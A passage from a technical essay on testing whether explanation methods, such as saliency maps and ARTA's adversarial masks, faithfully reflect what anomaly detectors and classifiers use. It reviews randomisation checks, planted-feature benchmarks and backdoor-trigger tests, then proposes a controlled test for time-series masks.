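Later methods try to reduce such effects. Hsieh, Fang and Wei describe ROAD, which fills the gaps with noisy interpolation so that the mask's outline carries less information, and F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model on random masks before the test. For an anomaly detector, one could fine-tune a copy on normal windows with random stretches filled in, then test the adversarial masks on the copy and the original. If a mask raises the original's score but hardly affects the copy's, the original was probably reacting to the filler. If both scores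 rise well above those for random masks, the filler is a less likely explanation, though fine-tuning also makes the copy a slightly different detector.

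## Testing on models whose reasoning is known

The tests so far infer what a trained detector relies on from how its score responds to edits, and every kind of edit introduces its own distortions. Researchers can avoid much of this inference by controlling what a network can use and then comparing the explanation with the known answer.

### Labels on the data and facts about the model

The known answer has to be about how the model reasons. Suppose we rebuild the eight-step detector so that it receives only half of the record 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, whose annotated window is steps 3 to 6. The detector still sums the squared differences between successive readings, and the search still replaces one step with 0 to raise the score.

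| Steps the detector receives | Original score | Worst step to replace | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 18 | 4 or 5 | 36 |
| 1 to 4 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 to 8 | 9 | 5 | 18 |

Every row has the same record and label, so any measure of localisation gives a fixed mask the same result each time. A mask over the whole annotated window would always score a perfect overlap. But for each half-blind detector, two of the mask's four steps would be readings the detector never received, and marking those as important is wrong under any definition of "important".

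Many time series benchmarks supply a known answer about the data rather than about the model. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) builds each series from background noise plus a pattern in a recorded window, such as a bump for one class and a burst of oscillation for the other, and scores explanations by their overlap with that window. The usual assumption is that an accurate classifier must be using the pattern, since nothing else separates the classes. Baer warns that this fails if the software accidentally leaves another difference between the classes, such as a different average level.

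A benchmark based on the design of the data can also fail when the data contain no accidental cues. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. Such a benchmark would have given a faithful explanation a lower score for leaving out the central objects.

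Recent papers on time series deal with this problem to varying degrees. *TimeSAE* (2026) treats the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, as the true explanation for a classifier of irregular heart rhythms, although a classifier could also use the spacing between beats. *AnchorMoE* (2026) plants short wave patterns in series of 128 steps, adds competing distractors, and tests explanations only on series that the model classified correctly. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) plants the readings that determine the future values, so it can score explanations of a forecast without editing any input. Its comparison includes Dynamask, the mask search by Crabbé and van der Schaar. These tests are harder and better controlled than measuring overlap with human labels, but a trained model could still reach its answer in another way.

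### Randomising the model

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that requires no knowledge of the right explanation. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency map changed. A map that stays the same can't reflect anything the network learned. They also retrained networks on shuffled labels, which should also change the map. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, failed the test on weights, while plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Sarpong and Commey call such tests necessary but not sufficient.

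The result depends on how one measures the change. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the cosine similarity between a medical image classifier's built-in maps from before and after randomisation was 0.963, which suggests little change, but the overlap between their top tenths of image patches was only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity wherever their peaks lie, so overlap and rank correlation are safer measures.

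*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds useful controls in a study of a weather-forecasting network. It compares the trained network's maps with those of randomised networks, the maps of differently randomised networks with each other, and the trained network's maps with the input. The last comparison tests whether the maps merely trace the weather pattern, and their spatial similarity to the input was close to zero.

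ARTA's generator takes only the window as input, so randomising the detector and rerunning the saved generator would produce exactly the same mask. For this check to be meaningful, an evaluator has to train a new generator against the randomised detector. This tests the method of making masks rather than the original generator.

A correct mask may also stay in place after randomisation. Suppose each of the seven differences in the eight-step detector gets its own random positive weight. Replacing step 4 with 0 adds a jump on each side. Replacing step 3 adds only one of those jumps and removes an existing one, so it always raises the score less. By the same argument, replacing step 5 always raises the score more than replacing step 6. The record and the detector's structure therefore ensure that the single replacement that raises the score most is at step 4 or step 5, whatever the weights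 are. An evaluator who expected the mask to move would reject a search that had found the right answer every time.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation check only to complement other tests, because critics have found faults in the version that randomises from the output layers down. For adversarial masks, it is better to test whether a mask made for the randomised detector raises that detector's score more than the mask made for the original detector does. If both raise it equally, their similarity is not evidence against the method.

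### Making the model use a planted feature

One way to know which feature a network uses is to make the other features useless for predicting the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) did this with photographs of similar bird species in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They first reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird no longer carried any information about the label. Then they altered only the photographs with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region. A network that ignores the alteration would average 50% accuracy, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. More generally, if each label is kept with probability r and flipped otherwise, the highest average accuracy a network can reach without using the alteration is max(r, 1 − r).

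Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A good map of such a network should put nearly all its weight on the altered region. SHAP, the best of the five methods, put 69% there on average, in regions that covered 40% of the image. The maps were better at showing that a watermark was present than that one was absent, although the network could learn just as much from its absence. Because absence is informative, Zhou and colleagues count the whole area where an alteration could appear as part of the right answer. A similar weakness would matter for an anomaly detector, since some anomalies, such as a dropout or a missing pulse, are also absences.

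The random relabelling is why we can be sure which explanation is correct. An earlier benchmark paired dogs and birds with particular backgrounds and used the background as the correct explanation. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it could classify them from the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) created a benchmark called SMERF to test rules more complicated than reliance on a single planted feature. Its images are 64 pixels square and can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, which gives 12 combinations. Seven labelling rules determine the right explanation. Under a simple rule, the label depends only on whether the large box is present. Under a more complex one, it depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

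For each rule, Kim and colleagues trained a network and checked that it was almost perfectly accurate on new images from every combination. They confirmed which objects the network used by comparing images that differed in one object. They counted a saliency map as successful if more than half its weight fell on the objects that mattered for that image.

Under the simple rules, most of the leading methods met this standard on average. Under the five complex rules, only one method succeeded on every combination, and only for one rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted essentially every object, so a user could not have used its maps to tell the seven rules apart. Results were even worse when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

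Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiment with networks trained to withstand attacks. Plain gradient maps improved under the simple rules, but every method still did worse under the complex ones. ARTA's adversarial training may likewise make its masks tidier without making them better at describing a rule that combines several readings.

### Inputs that cannot affect the output

Besides planting a feature that a network must use, researchers can cut the connections between an output and part of the input, so that the output can't depend on that part whatever the network has learned. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own separate path to an output. Any weight that a map for one output puts on the other three photographs must therefore be wrong. They put the same class in two opposite corners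 to catch methods that mark every instance of a class whether or not the output depends on it.

Gradient-based methods passed almost perfectly, because the output's gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well, because editing a disconnected photograph doesn't change the output. Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class, and RISE, which averages the responses to random masks, gave noisy maps for about half the images. Rao and colleagues point out that the design can't show whether the marks inside the connected photograph are right.

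Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a more ordinary network that received no information from the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows, about 24% of the area. Its top five predictions still included the correct class for 87.0% of the test images, compared with 90.4% without this restriction. They then made images with one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the hidden part.

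They measured each map's size as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, then divided the hidden part's size by the whole map's size. A map with equal weight everywhere would score about 49%.

| Method | Share in the hidden part |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% |

Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo's randomisation checks, which shows that it responds to the network's weights, but it still marks places the network can't use. HiResCAM's perfect score is less impressive because it left 61% of the image blank, including a large area that the network used.

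Opti-CAM is the method here most similar to an adversarial mask, because it runs an optimisation for each image. However, it only optimises how whole layers of features are combined, so it can't switch off just the hidden part of a layer. This can make it mark the wrong place. ARTA's masks don't have this limitation, because they act directly on the input, with a separate weight for each time step.

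AttributionLab goes furthest, because Zhang and colleagues set every weight of their network by hand. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it only counts the pixels of certain colours. They tested the extremal masks of Fong and colleagues on it. The masks covered most of the pixels that supported the output but also included many that didn't, so they had high recall and low precision. The same may be true of other optimised masks, although extremal masks are smooth by design and ARTA's need not be.

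The hand-built network also made it possible to test two tools that earlier sections relied on. Integrated Gradients and occlusion met Zhang and colleagues' standard when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey, but failed it when the baseline was black. When the network behaved unpredictably on unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might, an insertion test's ranking of explanation methods had a correlation of only 0.02 with the true ranking, compared with 0.42 without that behaviour.

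### Hidden triggers and trends

A backdoor is a feature that an attacker plants in a working model. For example, the attacker may train the model further on images with a small white square in the corner and a false label, until the square alone produces that label. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, use backdoors to test explanations on inputs that the model has learned to handle. They were dissatisfied with removal tests because randomly chosen features often scored best. In one example, deleting the 20% of code that a gradient map ranked highest lowered a vulnerability detector's score by 72%, while deleting a random 20% lowered it by 88%.

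They propose three tests, each of which follows a gradual change and measures the correlation between the model's behaviour and the explanation:

- Save the model at intervals while it learns the backdoor. As the false label becomes more probable, the explanation should cover more of the trigger.
- Show the finished model a growing part of the trigger, from 10% to 100%, and make the same comparison.
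- Save an ordinary model during training. The explanation should change a lot while the model's loss is changing quickly, and settle down when the loss does.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Integrated Gradients had an average correlation of 0.62 over the three tests and occlusion had 0.71. Results were more mixed on text, malware and vulnerability data. Integrated Gradients was one of the two best methods on the vulnerability data with only 0.45.

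A map that simply marks bright pixels could achieve a high correlation on the partial trigger without using the model, because it would cover more of the white square as the square grows. It would fail when the model changes and the image stays the same, because its coverage would not change. The correlation also ignores how much of the trigger a map covers. A map whose coverage rose from 1% to 3% could correlate perfectly with the model's behaviour and still be useless.

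He and colleagues conclude that removal tests are unsuitable for anomaly detection because setting some features to zero may make malicious software look harmless but doesn't make harmless software look malicious. That holds for their malware data, where a zero can stand for an instruction that does nothing, but not for sensor readings. In the eight-step detector, a zero in the middle of a steady signal doubles the score. He and colleagues' models were also classifiers trained on labelled examples, and a detector trained only on normal data needs a different way to plant a cue.

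### A proposed test for adversarial masks

These designs can be combined into a test for ARTA or a similar method. The test described below is a proposal, and its expected results are predictions. Hojjati and Armanfard's main text includes neither a randomised detector nor one with known reasoning.

**One test uses a detector that ignores half of each window.** The detector receives only the first 50 of the 100 time steps and calculates its reconstruction error over those 50. Its input has to be restricted as well as its error, because an autoencoder that receives all 100 steps could use later readings to reconstruct earlier ones. Masked steps are filled with sensor means, which must also come from the visible half so that the hidden readings can't affect the score. This can be checked by changing every hidden reading at random and confirming that the score stays exactly the same. The generator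 is then trained against this detector, and the whole test is repeated with a detector that ignores the first half.

A faithful mask should not mark the half of the window that the detector ignores. A randomly placed run of 10 steps has a 45% chance of falling entirely in the visible half, so the test needs many windows. Repeating the test on the mirrored detector, which ignores the other half, identifies a mask generator that always marks the same place.

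This part of the test would also settle what a high weight means in ARTA. Weights in the ignored half can't affect the score, so only the size penalty acts on them. They should drift towards 0 if the code penalises what the mask keeps, as the printed equations do, or towards 1 if it penalises what the mask removes. Whichever value they drift towards should count as "unmarked" when the evaluator reads the rest of the mask. Since λ is only 0.01, the drift may be slow, so the evaluator should fix a cut-off before looking at the results.

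**Plant a cue outside the annotated window.** Suppose every healthy record contains a timing pulse of 4 at step 2, and the detector's score is the squared difference between that reading and 4. In a faulty record, the pulse weakens to 3 and a much larger fault appears at steps 5 and 6, which annotators label:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
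| Score after replacing the step with 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original score is 1. Repairing the fault leaves it at 1, while restoring the pulse brings it to 0. The correct mask is step 2, which is outside the annotated window. Because the detector uses only one reading, the correct mask is the same whether it is meant to show what produced the score or what could raise it. A rule that marks the largest values or the largest jumps would choose the wrong steps, because both occur in the fault.

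The pulse has to weaken rather than disappear. If it dropped to 0, replacing it with 0 would change nothing, so even a perfect search could not find a mask that raises the score.

For a real detector, the pulse should come at a different time in each window, and the detector should receive only a short stretch around it. In a more realistic version, the experimenter trains an ordinary autoencoder on complete windows. Random relabelling doesn't work here because the autoencoder learns without labels, but the experimenter can include the fault's pattern in the normal training data. The autoencoder then learns to reconstruct that pattern, and people can still label it as a fault in the test records. Testing four kinds of record, with the pulse normal or weak and the fault present or absent, will show whether the detector's score depends on the pulse alone.

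Researchers can also give the detector new random weights several times, freeze them each time, and train a fresh generator against each randomised detector. The ignored half should stay unmarked, because random weights can't restore a missing connection. In the version with complete windows, a randomised detector has not learned to depend on the pulse, so the masks should no longer favour it beyond what its size and shape would explain. Comparing masks from different random detectors shows how much similarity to expect from the data and the architecture.

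| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The mask marks the ignored half | The mask is wrong about this detector, provided the evaluator has read high and low weights correctly |
| The mask marks the pulse and leaves out the annotated fault | The mask reflects what the detector uses, and its poor overlap with the label is no fault |
| The mask marks the annotated fault and leaves out the pulse | The mask locates the event or its large values, and is unfaithful despite good localisation |
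| The mask marks both | The mask includes what the detector uses but can't separate it from other conspicuous readings |
| The mask marks neither | The search failed, or the size limit or filler kept it from using the pulse |
| The mask stays the same for a random detector and raises its score as much as a fresh search does | The data and the architecture determine the answer, so randomisation settles nothing |
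| The mask stays the same for a random detector and hardly raises its score | The mask describes the data and not the detector |
| The mask changes for a random detector | The method responds to the weights, but the mask may still be wrong |

The evaluator could also run a trend test by blending an ordinary anomaly score with the pulse score and raising the pulse score's share from 0 to 1 in small steps. A full search at each step shows where the worst-case mask should move to the pulse, and the generator's masks should move at about the same point.

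ARTA's masks mark only time steps, so these tests can't show whether the masks identify the right sensor. If one detector used only a pump's motor current, another used only its oil temperature, and both readings changed in the same minute, the correct mask could be identical for both detectors. The pulse and the fault must therefore occur at different times. Testing reliance on a particular sensor would require masks with a separate weight for each sensor, as in Dynamask.

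### Objections and replies

Planted cues may be much simpler than the patterns a real detector learns. In SMERF, methods that did well with one relevant object did badly when the rule combined several. Success with a single pulse is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well a mask will do in a plant. Failure is stronger evidence, since a mask that can't find one pulse is unlikely to find the relevant signals among 52 channels. The experimenter can also make the rule harder, for instance by having the detector check the pulse only when the pressure is high, and put the pulse into real recordings instead of a flat background.

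The detector may also learn something other than the cue alone, like the network in AttributionLab that ignored the central objects. This is a serious problem for the version with an ordinary autoencoder, and the four kinds of record can reveal it but not fix it. If the score responds to both the pulse and the fault, the experimenter should discard that detector or work out a new right answer for it. The version with cut connections avoids the problem because no information gets through those connections, whatever the detector learned, but its detector is less natural.

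Success on a built model doesn't guarantee success on a deployed one. Zhang and colleagues accept this and say their own test can only reject methods. The problem is worse than usual for ARTA because its generator and detector train together, so the generator tested on the built detector is not the one whose masks an engineer would see. The test is more informative if the built detector has the same architecture, training data and λ as the deployed one and differs only in the connections that the experimenter cut. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar "dry run" on models that are certain to use known features before anyone interprets the real one. The deployed generator would still need its own comparison with randomly moved masks and fresh searches, but the test could first rule out a method that marks readings its detector never received.
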